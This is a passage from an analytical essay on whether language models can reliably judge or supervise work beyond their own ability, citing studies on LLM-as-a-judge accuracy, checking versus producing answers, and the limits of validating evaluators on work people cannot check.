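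Much of the evidence above supports this. Models misjudge many problems they can solve, and Sieker and Zarrieß found that judging an item correctly often did not predict producing the right response to it. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports similar results for GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The models scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When another model graded the candidates' work, its marks differed substantially from the examiners'.

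Validating a model's scores for one quality, such as accuracy, does not show that its scores for another, such as clarity, can be trusted. *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on corporate finance, had GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 score the same answers. On one type of task, their rankings for factual accuracy were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.944. On short business reports, their correlations for clarity, recency and relevance ranged from −0.03 to 0.29. Agreement on accuracy also doesn't prove that the two judges were right, since they could share mistakes.

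A model's skill at writing answers is still some evidence of its skill at judging them. Both Sun and colleagues and Lin and colleagues found that models that solved more problems usually judged better on average. A developer with no other information should therefore choose a strong model as the judge, but still won't know how often the judge will be wrong. Performance isn't a fully reliable guide to judgment in people either. Kruger and Dunning give the example of basketball coaches who judge well what they can't do themselves.

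Validation also needs trustworthy labels. *ICBCBench* (2026) compared model judges with finance experts on long financial reports, using expert-written marking guides. The judges agreed with the experts on which of two reports was better 72.9% of the time, more often than the experts agreed with one another. By the only standard available, the judges are about as good as another expert, but that standard is loose, and the researchers had first filtered the comparison for consistency among the human markers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that people's labels may stop being a reliable standard in some settings as models improve.

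*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found that people and models could agree well on average about how good summaries were but differ over which ones were hard to judge. If developers can predict which summaries are easy for people and hard for models, they can send those to people. But people can't rely on their own sense of which cases are difficult to tell where a model judge is likely to fail.

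### The case that checking is easier

The opposing view is that checking work is easier than producing it, so a model should be able to supervise work somewhat beyond its own ability. Davidson and colleagues support this view by arguing that a verdict takes fewer choices than an answer and that many solutions are easier to check than to find.

This argument is sound when an answer is easy to check, as with a finished sudoku or code that a program can test. It also works when people can break a check into small parts. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) first used one general model to judge whole proofs, and its verdicts agreed poorly with people's. The researchers then assigned the final answer and four kinds of reasoning error to separate judges, whose combined verdicts reached an F1 of 0.93 on the same 80 examples. Avoiding most of the remaining failures required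 a deeper grasp of the mathematics. This is a problem for supervision because catching a capable model's mistakes is likely to require the same understanding.

When there is no quick way to check an answer, the judge has to work it out itself. A judge cannot quickly tell that $7,875 is right and $3,000 is wrong without knowing the accounting rule, and the judges that could not answer such questions did not judge the answers well. A judge that relies on recognising answers it has met before also has trouble with facts that change. The models in Davidson and colleagues' study accepted the old answer along with the new one.

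A model can be better at checking answers than at producing them and still be a poor supervisor. For example, a model might answer 10% of a set of hard questions correctly and pick the right answer from a pair 65% of the time. It would be better at checking even after a correction for guessing, which lowers the 65% to 30%. But it would still prefer the wrong answer in 35% of pairs.

### Work that people cannot check

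Neither position shows how far to trust an evaluator on work that people can't check. Validating the evaluator requires answers that somebody knows to be right, and by definition this work has none. Easy checks are reassuring where they exist, but people or ordinary programs can often do them too, in which case the work wasn't beyond checking.

Statistical corrections don't remove the need for such answers. Some methods use a few reliable labels to estimate how biased a judge is, then correct a large number of its verdicts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can cut the number of reliable labels needed by more than half. In experiments, the savings were even smaller. The newest models are often better than any available judge, so this limit usually applies when evaluating them.

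Researchers can imitate the problem by giving a judge questions that it can't answer but experts can, as Krumdick and colleagues did. The results show how a judge performs on questions beyond its own ability but not beyond people's. Anyone who applies these results to harder work assumes that the judge will keep failing in the same way, and the order in which models learn gives some reasons for and against that assumption.

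Davidson and colleagues' models could verify facts before they could state them, but with too little exposure to a fact they could do neither. If evaluation works the same way, a model will judge well on work slightly beyond what it can produce and no better than chance on work far beyond it. The judges' low scores in Krumdick and colleagues' study would then be averages over questions a judge had nearly mastered and questions it knew nothing about. A model's good results on the hardest work people can check would be weak evidence that it can judge much harder work.

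In the experiment on forgetting, further training damaged the models' verification less than their generation, so a model's scores for producing work may understate how well it judges material it learned earlier. This would matter to a developer choosing a judge by its scores on writing or problem-solving.

But if West and colleagues are right, evaluators should do worst on work that reads well but contains a specific error, even when they could have written a correct version. GPT-4's preference for polished but wrong news summaries is an example. Solving the problem first should help with this kind of failure, as it did for Sun and colleagues' model, but not with work that is beyond the model's knowledge.

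Children's mistakes suggest how an evaluator could pass every available test and still fail later. Two-year-olds who act out a girl pulling a boat, when told that the boat pulled the girl, still understand most of what adults say to them, because adults mostly describe likely events. An evaluator that accepted whatever seemed plausible would also do well on routine work, where plausible answers are usually right. It would fail on harder work when the right answer was surprising, and a test of routine work would not reveal this.
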